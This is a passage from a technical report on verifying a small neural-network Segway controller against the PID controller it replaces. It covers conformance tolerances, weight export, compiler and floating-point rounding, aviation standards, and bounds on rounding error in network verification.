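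If P = D = 0.5, the network would pass every check on the diagonal, where its error never exceeds 0.015. But for a tilt of 1 and a rate of 0, it outputs 0.9003, while the old controller would output 0.5.

For a network this small, one can settle the matter without Marabou. N − F is an affine function inside the triangle where the network is off and another affine function in the rest of the square. An affine function on a polygon takes its extreme values at the corners, so the largest error must occur at one of six points:

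| x₁ | x₂ | Network | Old controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0157 | 0 | 0 | 0.0157P |
| 0 | 0.1451 | 0 | 0.1451D |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9003 | P |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0846 | D |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9993 | P + D |

For nonnegative P and D, the error is at most 0.085 on the whole square exactly when P is between about 0.815 and 0.985, D is at most about 0.170, and P + D is between about 0.914 and 1.084. Anyone who knows P and D can check these conditions in a minute.

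Larger networks have too many corners for this, but the cells can still be avoided when the specification is linear. An engineer can add a few neurons that carry the inputs through unchanged (ReLU doesn't alter numbers between 0 and 1) and a linear output that computes N − F. A verifier can then search the entire range for a large error without using V.

### Rounding is a separate error

The tolerance of 0.085 measures how badly the trained network fits the old controller. It doesn't include rounding, although Attala and colleagues describe the tolerance as a way to capture "numerical instability" in a model's predictions. N and F are functions on the real numbers, so the same misfit would exist on a computer with unlimited precision.

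Rounding adds further error. When Attala compared the Java, C++ and Python versions, the maximum error on 30,000 evenly spaced test inputs was 10⁻⁶. This gives a good idea of the size of the error but doesn't bound it for inputs between those tested.

Attala points out that conformance isn't transitive, which matters when combining the two errors. Even if the code conforms to the network and the network conforms to the old controller, the code may not conform to the old controller with the same ε. Suppose three controllers output 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 for the same input. Neighbouring values are within 0.085 of each other, but the first and last are 0.16 apart. Conformance isn't antisymmetric either, because the controllers that output 0.50 and 0.58 conform to each other without being equal.

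The argument works if the tolerances add up. Let C(x) be the output of the deployed controller, and let η be a bound on its rounding error. For one cycle, with the same inputs and the same output channel, the triangle inequality gives

|C(x) − F(x)| ≤ |C(x) − N(x)| + |N(x) − F(x)| < η + 0.085001.

If somebody proved that η is at most 10⁻⁶, the total would be 0.085002. The code would then conform to the old controller within that total, provided it also reads its inputs and sends its output in the model's order.

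This calculation assumes that the code and the model receive identical inputs. In practice, the code normalises the sensor readings in finite precision, so the network receives x′ instead of x. How much this matters depends on the network's Lipschitz constant, a number L such that changing every input by at most d changes the output by at most L·d. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so for the Segway network one can take

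L = 0.744636 × (1.22838 + 0.132874) ≈ 1.0136.

An error of up to 0.001 in each input therefore shifts the output by at most 0.00102. The full bound for one cycle is

|C(x′) − F(x)| < η + 1.0136·d + 0.085001,

or about 0.08602 with d = 0.001 and η = 10⁻⁶. Multiplying weights in this way also gives a valid constant for deeper networks, though it is often far larger than necessary.

### Connecting the network to other components

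Attala also notes that conformance isn't compositional in general. Conformance allows no slack on inputs, but a second component that reads the network's output receives a slightly different value from the one the old controller would have sent. If the second component has a Lipschitz constant, that constant multiplies the error. Some components have no such constant. For example, a program that stops the motors when a number exceeds a limit can turn a difference of 10⁻⁹ into the difference between full power and no power.

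The Segway avoids this problem because BalanceSTM passes the tolerance on to each motor command unchanged, and its guard doesn't depend on the network's output. If networks replaced all three PID controllers, the three tolerances would add up in both motor commands. This includes the left motor command, where BalanceSTM subtracts the rotation result, because errors can have either sign.

In 2025, Attala and colleagues nevertheless rely on "the compositionality of conformance" to reduce the endless control loop to a single cycle. This is easy to justify, despite the apparent conflict with the thesis, because the loop keeps no memory between cycles. If both controllers receive the same sequence of inputs, every output of the network is within ε of the old controller's output. On a moving robot, the two controllers wouldn't receive the same sequence, because each command affects the next tilt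 reading.

### Other ways to link a network to a system

Attala and colleagues compare their York method with Vehicle, a specification language by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024). An engineer writes a property of a network in Vehicle, and the tool translates it into input for Marabou and into a loss function, so that training can push the network towards the property. The York method does not address training, but its theorems cover the step from the inequality to the behaviour of the software. Vehicle's developers leave the proof about the whole system to a separate prover.

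Brucker and Stell (2023) define networks in Isabelle, either as graphs or as layers in the style of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. According to Attala and colleagues, Brucker and Stell's tools can import a trained TensorFlow network and prove that a conversion between file formats is correct. This would be useful for a deployed controller, because a network usually passes through several formats before reaching the robot. However, Brucker and Stell study networks in isolation, mainly for classification. Attala suggests replacing Marabou with their approach, which would remove the restriction to bounded inputs. Brucker and Stell's proofs also use real arithmetic, so the rounding error would remain.

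Raman, Gupta and Jeppu (2023) replace controllers in Simulink, a widely used tool for designing control systems, with neural networks and prove properties of the whole diagram. Their approach is closer to the code, since Simulink users can generate C code and check it with a model checker for C programs. But as Attala and colleagues object, this work has no formal semantics for the networks and no general notion of conformance. It therefore offers no ready-made way to state how far a network may deviate from the controller it replaces.

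### Using the result in an assurance case

Companies in safety-critical industries often have to present such results in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "the control system is acceptably safe to operate" into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate much of this for RoboChart models. An engineer writes a requirement in controlled English using templates. Software turns it into a formal assertion, runs FDR, Isabelle or the probabilistic model checker PRISM, and inserts the result into the assurance case. The automation is meant to keep the evidence up to date, since people often change a system without repeating the proofs.

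Retraining a network is a change of this kind, because new weights invalidate every earlier unsat result. Marabou isn't among the five existing tools that Yan and colleagues list, so someone would have to extend their software or enter the conformance result by hand. The York toolchain for networks still had manual steps in 2025.

In Yan and colleagues' notation, the Segway result could support the goal "the tilt network's output stays within 0.085001 of AnglePID's for normalised inputs from 0 to 1". The evidence would be the Isabelle theorem and Marabou's results for all 10,000 cells, and the context would identify the exact weights file. The notation also has a place for assumptions, which would have to include that the arithmetic is exact, that inputs stay in range, and that the verifier's own rounding doesn't invalidate its results.

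Assurance cases can go wrong where they connect a model to software. Yan and colleagues give the example of a claim that "a software requirement has been implemented", which rests on a claim that model checking has verified the requirement. But model checking covers only the RoboChart model, so the step to the software needs its own argument. For a neural controller, it would be safer to make each assumption about arithmetic and input ranges a separate goal that needs supporting evidence.

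## Confirming which function the robot computes

The tolerance of 0.085001 applies to one function N, with five specific parameters, ReLU on both layers and a specific input scaling. Adding a small rounding error η to that tolerance makes sense only if the robot's code computes N, and code that computes a different function may not produce an error message. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 reported issues in software that runs large language models, where the program kept running but its output was wrong or inconsistent. About 19.4% of the issues came purely from floating-point precision, and the rest came from the framework, the model implementation or the low-level code for individual operations. A Segway runs far less software than a language model, but it still makes sense to check for ordinary mistakes before calculating rounding errors.

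### Exporting the weights

Attala suggests extracting the trained weights from Keras, a library for training neural networks, and writing them to the text file that the RoboChart model reads. The file allows up to seven decimal places in E notation, so a weight can have up to eight significant digits. The example in the thesis has only six, with its largest weight written as 1.22838e+00.

Recovering any binary32 number exactly from its decimal form takes nine significant digits. Seven digits fairly describes how precisely binary32 can represent a decimal number, but an export converts binary32 numbers to decimal. Between 0.1 and 0.125, for instance, neighbouring binary32 numbers are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart, while decimals with eight significant digits are 10⁻⁸ apart, so at least a quarter of the binary32 numbers in that interval have no eight-digit decimal of their own. The magnitude of the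 Segway's output bias, 0.107753, falls in this interval.

With six digits the loss is much larger. About 84 binary32 numbers round to 1.22838, so the trained weight could differ from the one in the file by up to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The normalised tilt is at most 1 and the output neuron multiplies by 0.744636, so this error can shift the network's output by up to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. If all five parameters are off by as much as six digits allow, the shift can reach 5.7 × 10⁻⁶. Rounding during the calculation adds only a few times 10⁻⁷ in binary32. Both errors are tiny next to 0.085, but an analysis that bounds only the rounding in the calculation omits the larger export error.

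The export error doesn't affect the proof if the robot's code and the proof use the same text file, because that file then defines the network. If the robot gets its weights from Keras by another route, the engineer has to add 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ to the error budget or repeat the proof with the exact weights. Using one file for both is simpler, but any performance figures measured in Keras then describe a slightly different network.

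Engineers can also avoid the loss entirely. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes two exact ways to export the weights of a network that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off. One is to write each weight as a hexadecimal floating-point literal, which C compilers accept. In this notation, the binary32 number closest to 1.22838 is 0x1.3a771cp+0. The other is to copy the raw bytes into the program. This makes compilation faster, but if the target processor stores bytes in the opposite order from the training computer and nobody swaps them, 1.22838 becomes about −2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ and the tilt has almost no effect on the network.

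Valot and colleagues also compute a checksum of the parameters, which the target computer verifies when it powers on. A checksum over the raw bytes could still match after a byte-order mistake, because the bytes haven't changed. Running a few inputs with known outputs through the network on the robot is therefore a useful additional check.

### Scaling and the last layer

The normalisation constants are part of the function, like the weights, but they are often stored in a different file. Suppose the proof uses a tilt range of −30 to 30 degrees and the robot's code uses −25 to 25. A tilt of 10 degrees should become 0.667, but the code makes it 0.7. The network's output is then too high by about 0.03, more than a third of the tolerance. A test with the Segway standing upright would not reveal the mistake, because both versions map a tilt of 0 to 0.5.

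Valot and colleagues specify the scaling formulas as separate requirements and take the constants from the range of each sensor or of the system that supplies the value. They test values inside each range, at its boundaries and outside it. Two readings per sensor are enough to check the constants, because two points determine a linear formula. Readings outside the range also show whether the code clips them.

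The activation function of the last layer also needs checking. Attala's file format specifies one activation function for all layers, which is ReLU in the Segway's file. Networks that output a continuous quantity usually have no ReLU on the last layer. The format can't describe such a network if its hidden layers use ReLU, although Attala notes that allowing a different function for each layer would be a simple extension.

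If the robot's version of the Segway network had a linear last layer, its output for two zero inputs would be −0.0144 instead of 0. With motor commands scaled from −100 to 100, the command would be about −102.9. The two versions differ only in the small triangle where the output neuron is off, about 0.11% of the unit square, so a test with 100 random inputs would miss the difference about nine times out of ten. The mistake would be harmless here because the error is still within 0.085, but another network might output negative numbers over half of its range.

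Engineers sometimes change an activation function on purpose. Valot and colleagues replaced the sigmoid functions in their network, which require an exponential, and the ReLU functions, which have no upper limit, with functions that clip a number to the interval from 0 to 1. The new network is faster and its internal values stay bounded, but it computes a different function, and they note that it may need further training to meet its accuracy requirement.

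### What 30,000 test inputs can show

Attala compared the Java, C++ and Python versions and found that their outputs differed by at most 10⁻⁶. This comparison could catch several of these mistakes. If the 30,000 test inputs formed a square grid, there were about 173 values per axis, and a few dozen points fell inside the small triangle. The test would then have exposed a linear last layer, swapped inputs or a mistyped weight in one of the versions.

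The test can't reveal a mistake that all the versions share. If each version reads the same six-digit file, they all have the same export error, and their outputs still match. Attala does not say where each version got its weights. Checking the export requires comparing the results with the predictions of the original Keras model.

The maximum difference of 10⁻⁶ is slightly surprising. Attala attributes it to single precision and differences between compilers, but for a network with five parameters these should account for only a few times 10⁻⁷. One of the programs may have printed its outputs to six decimal places, or the weights may have differed slightly. The test alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

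For inputs between the test points, one can derive a rough bound for this network. On a square grid, every input in the range lies within about 0.0029 of a test point along each axis. Assume that both programs compute ReLU networks with the Lipschitz constant of 1.0136 from the previous section, and ignore rounding. Each output can then change by at most 1.0136 × 0.0029 between an input and the nearest test point, so the two outputs differ by at most

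10⁻⁶ + 2 × 1.0136 × 0.0029 ≈ 0.006.

This is about 6,000 times the measured difference, but still well below 0.085. The calculation depends on knowing that both programs compute such networks, so it doesn't cover a stray branch in the code that affects only a few inputs.

The test also provides no evidence about inputs outside the range from 0 to 1. It included no NaN values, so the two ways of coding ReLU that treat NaN differently would have passed with identical results.

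### How exactly to define an operator

Many engineers move networks between tools in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores a network as a graph of operators and its weights. Verifiers commonly read ONNX files too, which should help ensure that the proof is about the same network the robot runs. But *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating properties of networks, points out that ONNX has no formal semantics. Two programs can therefore read the same file and treat an operator differently in cases the operator's description doesn't cover.

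Converting a network from one format to another can introduce errors. *Scalpel* (2025) tested software frameworks that run neural networks in cars and found that mismatched parameters after conversion led to NaN outputs and inconsistent results. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a model doesn't check it against the specification, so the engineer has to call the checker explicitly.

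*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail for describing a network. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | What the description fixes | For the Segway network |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | the mathematical function | the formulas for h and y |
| SL1 | number formats and out-of-range results | binary32, with infinity after an overflow |
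| SL2 | the order of every operation, and approximations of functions such as exp | add the products from first to last, then the bias |
| SL3 | processor instructions, registers and rounding mode | separate or fused multiplication and addition |

By their account, ONNX more or less reaches SL0 but not SL1. It records the number format but doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for that format.

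The York model doesn't fit this scheme exactly, because it uses real numbers, as at SL0, but its collators fix the order of every addition, as at SL2. An engineer who chose binary32 for the type Value and specified how ReLU treats NaN would have an SL2 description of the Segway network that lacked only the compiler and the processor.

### Compiler and processor settings

The most common mistake at SL3 is probably to overlook fused multiply-add (FMA), a processor instruction that computes x × y + z and rounds only the final result. Separate instructions round the product and then the sum. Take a neuron whose single input and weight are both 0.9998779296875, with a bias of −0.999755859375. In binary32, separate instructions give 0, but FMA gives the exact result, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. FMA is usually more accurate, but a program that uses it no longer computes exactly the same function as one that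 doesn't. The GCC compiler uses FMA by default on processors that support it, unless the engineer requests strict standard C.

Options such as GCC's -ffast-math are riskier because they allow the compiler to reorder sums, replace division with multiplication by a reciprocal, and assume that no NaN ever occurs. Under this last assumption, the compiler can delete a NaN check that the engineer added for safety. Anyone relying on a proof should switch these options off and record the compiler version, all its options and the processor's rounding mode.

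Library versions belong in the same record, because a library can add the products in a different order after an update. On some platforms the order can also change between runs of the same program without an update, because the software times several versions of an operation just before running the network and picks the fastest. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) recounts how Schlögl and colleagues traced differing outputs to this process, called auto-tuning. A small network in compiled C code normally has no auto-tuning, but a robot that runs its network on a graphics processor might.

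### Measured differences

Valot and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for two helicopter networks, a recurrent network that estimates the aircraft's weight and a feed-forward ReLU network that calculates loads. They compared the outputs of the trained Keras models with those of other implementations on an Intel server and an embedded PowerPC processor, with compiler optimisation turned off.

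For the feed-forward network, the largest difference in 32-bit arithmetic over 2,000 samples was 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the server and 7 × 10⁻⁷ on the PowerPC processor. For the recurrent network, it was 7 × 10⁻⁷ on both, over 4,288 samples. The accuracy requirements allowed differences of 0.015 for the feed-forward network and 0.008 for the recurrent network, more than 10,000 times the largest differences measured.

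Running the recurrent network in 64-bit arithmetic only slightly reduced its difference from the Keras model, to 6 × 10⁻⁷. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from rounding in the Keras model, which computes in 32 bits. A comparison with Keras therefore doesn't show how close a program is to the real-valued function in the proof.

In their 2026 paper, Valot and colleagues were stricter and required the deployed network to reproduce the trained one bit for bit. They tried nine builds on two processors, some with 32-bit floating-point numbers and some with 16-bit integers. Eight passed on all 2,110 test samples. The one that failed was a 32-bit build for the PowerPC processor, in which the compiler had used FMA. The same code passed when they compiled it with the strict option, which disables FMA. Replacing the sigmoids probably helped too, since libraries approximate the exponential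 function in different ways.

Requiring a bit-for-bit match is convenient because any difference indicates a mistake. A match on 2,110 samples doesn't by itself prove a match on every input, but the results must always be identical if both programs perform the same operations in the same order and both processors follow IEEE 754. Matching the trained network doesn't remove the rounding error relative to the real-valued model, because the trained network also rounds.

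Larger systems show the same effects. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one language model gives different numerical scores for the same question on different software and hardware, usually without a visible change in the answer. Such differences can change the answer when two answers have almost equal scores, as *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains for models that classify medical images. The Segway network has no point at which a tiny difference abruptly changes the output, so a difference of 10⁻⁷ remains about that small.

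### What aviation standards ask for

Aviation has gone further than most industries in trying to regulate how a trained network is turned into code. Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported that the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments and gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

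The first issue will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only networks that are trained by supervised learning and don't change in operation. It will go no higher than design assurance level C, so it excludes software whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The Segway network would count as supervised, since it learned to imitate an existing controller. Many neural flight controllers learn by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue.

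The draft doesn't seem to set a numerical limit on the difference between the trained and the deployed network. According to Valot and colleagues, developers must describe the trained network unambiguously and show that the implementation preserves its meaning, but how they do this is largely up to them. Valot and colleagues propose subtracting the trained network's error from the required accuracy and treating the remainder as the largest error the implementation may add. For example, if the old Segway controller had P = 0.9 and D = 0.1, the network's largest error would be about 0.015. A total error limit of 0.085 would then leave about 0.07 for export, scaling and rounding combined.

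They checked their own budgets on test samples and leave a sound proof of the bound to future work. They also criticise a concept paper by EASA, the European aviation regulator, for limiting this check to the test set, which they say may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for verifying an implementation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and closed the public comment period in March 2026, but has yet to respond to the comments.

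A separate working group, SONNX, is trying to remove the ambiguity from ONNX by defining a safety-related profile, a restricted version of the format with precise operator definitions. The group presented its method and initial results in 2026 at DATE, a European design conference, according to DATE's *SONNX* session page. Critical Software, a participating company, describes work on formal, machine-checkable specifications of operators. The profile is still in development, so engineers can't yet rely on it to determine what an ONNX file means.

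In the 2026 helicopter paper, Valot and colleagues call the profile promising but object that it needs qualified tools, that it introduces a format few machine-learning engineers use, and that fixed algorithms for each operator rule out optimisations for particular hardware. Valot also co-authored the group's own paper on SONNX. The resulting loss of speed is a serious problem for large networks but matters much less for small controllers. The quadcopter network of Hegre and colleagues, for example, needs only a small part of each control cycle and would probably have time for strict arithmetic.

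## Bounding floating-point error

The error budget of the Segway controller includes η, the maximum difference that rounding can cause between the code's output and the real-valued network's output. The value used so far, η = 10⁻⁶, is a guess. Attala's test results are consistent with it, but they cover only the inputs tested. For a network this small, a pocket calculator is enough to derive a proper bound. The same method works for larger networks but gives looser bounds.

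### Rounding in a single neuron

The calculation applies the rounding formula for a single operation again and again:

fl(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

Here ∘ is one of the four basic operations, fl(…) is the computed result, and u is the unit roundoff, about 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ in binary32.

Suppose a neuron adds three products from first to last. The product w₁x₁ goes through one multiplication and two additions, so it ends up as w₁x₁(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃). The last product goes through one multiplication and one addition, so it picks up only two such factors. In a sum of n products, no product goes through more than n roundings. Therefore

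fl(w·x) = w₁x₁(1 + θ₁) + … + wₙxₙ(1 + θₙ), with |θᵢ| ≤ (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

The usual name for (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 is γₙ. Subtracting the exact sum gives the standard error bound for a dot product:

|fl(w·x) − w·x| ≤ γₙ(|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

When nu is far below 1, γₙ is almost exactly nu. For a neuron with 64 inputs, γₙ is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶.

The absolute values matter because large products of opposite sign can cancel and leave a small sum with a large error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out that the bound holds for any order of addition, so one calculation covers the billions of orders in which a compiler might add 15 products. The bound also covers fused multiply-add, which only removes roundings.

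### The Segway network in binary32

For inputs between 0 and 1, every number in the Segway's hidden neuron is positive and reaches its maximum when both inputs are 1. Each operation adds an error of at most u times its largest result:

| Operation | Largest result | New error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22838 × x₁ | 1.22838 | 1.228u | 1.228u |
| 0.132874 × x₂ | 0.132874 | 0.133u | 1.361u |
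| add the two products | 1.361254 | 1.361u | 2.723u |
| add the bias 0.125424 | 1.486678 | 1.487u | 4.209u |
| ReLU | 1.486678 | 0 | 4.209u |
| multiply by 0.744636 | 1.107034 | 1.107u | 4.241u |
| subtract 0.107753 | 0.999281 | 0.999u | 5.241u |
| ReLU | 0.999281 | 0 | 5.241u |

The multiplication in the sixth row shrinks the old error from 4.209u to 3.134u, then adds 1.107u of new error. ReLU adds no error, because comparing a number with zero involves no rounding. It can't enlarge the old error either, since max(0, a) and max(0, b) are never further apart than a and b. The table ignores products of two δs, which together total less than 10⁻¹².

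The total is 5.241u, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. Code that starts each sum with the bias stays within the same bound.

This assumes that the weights and inputs are exact, but rounding them to binary32 introduces a relative error of up to u in each. In the hidden neuron, the two weights and the two inputs contribute 2 × 1.361u and the bias 0.125u, together 2.848u. Multiplying by the output weight reduces this to 2.121u. Rounding the output weight adds 1.107u, and rounding the output bias adds 0.108u. The three terms add 3.335u, bringing the total to 8.576u, or 5.1 × 10⁻⁷.

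Real errors are usually smaller. With both inputs equal to 1, binary32 code that adds the products and then the bias is off by 3 × 10⁻⁸, and code that starts with the bias and adds the products from last to first is off by 9 × 10⁻⁸.

Attala observed a maximum difference of 10⁻⁶ between the Java, C++ and Python versions. The Java version computes in binary64, so its rounding error is at most about 10⁻¹⁵, and its output should differ from the binary32 version's by at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁷. Two binary32 programs with the same weights and inputs should differ by at most 6.3 × 10⁻⁷. Floating-point rounding alone therefore can't explain a difference of 10⁻⁶, unless the reported figure was rounded up to the next power of ten.

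With η = 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, the deployed network stays within 0.0850016 of the old controller on the verified range, if it receives the same inputs apart from their rounding. The tolerance of 0.085 is over 160,000 times as large as η. Rounding error remains small relative to the tolerance when the code also scales the inputs and outputs. If the code converts a tilt between −30 and 30 degrees to the range from 0 to 1, it subtracts once and divides once, so each input carries a relative error of 2u instead of u. The conversion back to motor commands between −100 and 100 multiplies the network's error by 200 and rounds twice more. The command is then off by at most about 0.00013, compared with a tolerance of 17 on the same scale.

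### Larger networks

With more layers it is easier to keep two running numbers. Let A be a bound on the size of the numbers entering a layer and E a bound on their errors. For a layer with n inputs, let S be the largest sum of absolute weights in any of its neurons and B the largest absolute bias. After the layer, the new bounds are

A′ = S·A + B

E′ = S·E + κₙ·S·(A + E) + u·B, where κₙ = γₙ + u(1 + γₙ).

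The term S·E is the error from the previous layer, scaled by the weights. The rest is new rounding error, and κₙ is roughly (n + 1)u because adding the bias rounds the sum once more. If the inputs are exact, the recursion starts from E = 0. For the Segway, it gives an error bound of 4.209u after the hidden layer and 5.456u, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, at the output. The output bound is slightly larger than the one in the table because the recursion doesn't use the fact that the output bias is negative.

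Murray derives a similar recursion for whole vectors and has proved it in the theorem prover Rocq. It replaces S with the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can lengthen any vector. If D bounds the length of the error vector and r the length of the exact vector entering the layer, the new error bound for a ReLU layer is

D′ = (‖W‖ + κₙ‖|W|‖)·D + κₙ‖|W|‖·r + u‖b‖ + a tiny term for underflow.

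|W| is the weight matrix with all signs made positive. It appears because rounding errors needn't cancel where the products do. Applied to the Segway, this recursion gives 4.1 × 10⁻⁷.

If we ignore the biases and assume that inputs are at most 1 and every layer has the same S, the error bound after L layers is roughly u·Sᴸ times the sum of n + 1 over the layers. The quadcopter network of Hegre and colleagues has 15, 64 and 32 inputs in its three layers of weights, so that sum is 16 + 65 + 33 = 114. If S were 2, the bound would be 114 × 8u, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. If S were 10, it would be 7 × 10⁻³. Large weights therefore increase the bound far more than a few extra neurons do. Extra width raises both n and S if the weights don't get smaller.

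Such bounds assume that every rounding goes in the worst direction, which almost never happens. Valot and colleagues measured a difference of only 7 × 10⁻⁷ on a ReLU network that calculates helicopter loads. A loose bound is still good enough if it is much smaller than the tolerance, as it usually will be for small controllers in binary32.

### Overflow and underflow

The formula for a single operation fails when the result is too large for the format. Checking only a neuron's final sum can miss this, because a partial sum can overflow even when the final sum fits. For example, 2 × 10³⁸ + 2 × 10³⁸ − 10³⁸ is 3 × 10³⁸, which fits into binary32, but the first addition returns infinity.

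Murray therefore checks two conditions in every layer. No single product may reach the largest finite number, and the sum of the absolute products, enlarged by the factor 1 + γₙ, must stay below that number even after adding the largest bias and a tiny term for underflow. Both checks use the error bound from the previous layer, which is valid only if that layer didn't overflow. The input layer has no rounding error, so one can start there and alternate between checking for overflow and bounding the error. In the Segway network, no number exceeds 1.49 on the verified range, so the network cannot overflow there.

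At the small end of its range, binary32 gradually loses precision below 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The relative error of a product can then reach 100%, but its absolute error is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰. Adding a term of that size to the formula accounts for this error, and additions don't need the extra term. Some software instead replaces every result below the threshold with zero, so any operation, including an addition, can be off by up to 2⁻¹²⁶. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and offers no supported way to turn it off. For the Segway, the extra error is around 10⁻³⁷. In 16-bit floating point, the threshold is 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006, and the extra error can be significant.

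A wide layer can also make the bound useless, because γₙ grows without limit as nu approaches 1. The product nu reaches 1 at nearly 17 million inputs per neuron in binary32, but at only 2,048 in binary16.

### Other ways to account for rounding

Most verifiers don't account for rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers described as sound bound only the full-precision model, which they consider the wrong target. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, wrote that users who want sound results have few choices. There are a few more now, and they differ a lot in what they require.

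| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand error analysis | a bound on the rounding error for all inputs in a range and any order of addition | little work, but loose bounds for deep networks with large weights |
| Interval arithmetic with outward rounding | an interval that contains both the exact and the computed output | little computing time, but the intervals widen with every layer |
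| Bit-exact solving | the behaviour of one particular program, down to the last bit | often no answer, even for fairly small networks |
| Mixed-integer encoding with error terms | a property of the network that holds for any rounding within the stated limits | a search over the on-off patterns of the ReLUs |

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit. With outward rounding, the program rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if the intervals use the same precision and the same order of additions as the network, the network's rounded result must lie between the limits. However, intervals don't record that two values depend on the same inputs, so the limits can be much too wide. Suppose the old Segway controller had P = 0.9 and D = 0.1. Over the whole verified range, the network's output lies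 between 0 and 0.9993 and the old controller's between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic only shows that they differ by at most 1, although their largest true difference is 0.015. One remedy is to split the range into small cells. Another is DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons and traces these back to the inputs. DeepPoly is part of ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich that accounts for the network's own rounding.

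Bit-exact solving treats the controller as an ordinary program. A tool translates it into a logical formula about individual bits and searches for an input that violates the property. Testing every input would take too long, even for the Segway. Binary32 has about 1.07 billion numbers between 0 and 1, which makes 1.1 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 36 years.

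Solvers avoid most of that work, but they still fail on many problems. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight program verifiers on 912 problems. In the basic configuration, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 with no wrong answers, but ran out of time on 539 and out of memory on 211. CBMC solved 371 but also reported 121 violations that don't exist. When the researchers supplied source code for mathematical functions from the C library musl, CBMC's false alarms fell to 25, but it still gave no answer on more than half of the problems. PeSCo made a more dangerous mistake than false alarms, declaring between 10 and 27 faulty programs correct, depending on the configuration.

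A mixed-integer encoding describes the network with linear equations and a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU that records whether the neuron is on. Adding an error variable to every operation accounts for rounding. The Segway's first product becomes p = 1.22838x₁ + e, with e between −7.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 7.4 × 10⁻⁸. The solver then searches for the worst combination of inputs and rounding errors, so its answer applies to the property itself and η need not be added afterwards. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a tool of this kind, FMIPVerify, in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. According to Murray, they evaluated it on images of only 7 × 7 pixels. Solvers of this sort may also make rounding errors of their own.

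For the Segway, hand analysis is clearly the best choice. It takes a few minutes and leaves nearly the whole tolerance unused.

### How a real-arithmetic certificate fails

The most detailed recent evidence on what rounding does to a proof comes from networks that classify. A classifier outputs one score per class, and the highest score wins. It is robust at an input x if every input within some distance ρ of x gets the same class. (Murray calls this distance ε, but here ε is the conformance tolerance.) The margin m(x) is the winning score minus a competitor's. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, then

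m(x) > L·ρ

for every competitor guarantees robustness, because the margin can't fall to zero within that distance.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe a program that does this check in exact fractions, and they prove the program correct. They note that its certificates hold only if the network itself computes in real numbers. It was reasonable to hope that this wouldn't matter in practice, because L usually overestimates how quickly the margin changes and the slack might absorb the rounding.

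Murray tested this on the three image classifiers from the earlier work and found that the slack isn't always enough. A search close to the boundary between two classes produced 30 counterexamples for each network. In each one, the verified program certifies an input, but the binary32 network assigns a different class to another input within the certified distance. These distances are between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. They shrink as the format becomes more precise, from about 0.0004 to 0.009 in 16-bit floating point down to around 10⁻¹⁵ in binary64.

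A second search started from ordinary test images, used the distances for which people normally certify these networks (0.141 to 0.3), and found no counterexamples. The real-arithmetic certificates therefore seem to hold in practice for normally trained networks in binary32, although the certifier does not check that the rounding errors are small.

Murray then took a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in its last hidden layer, and chose output biases that cancel the effect. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and Lipschitz constants don't depend on biases. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were false at the usual distance. The same change produced 204 false certificates for a network that classifies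 pictures of clothing and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

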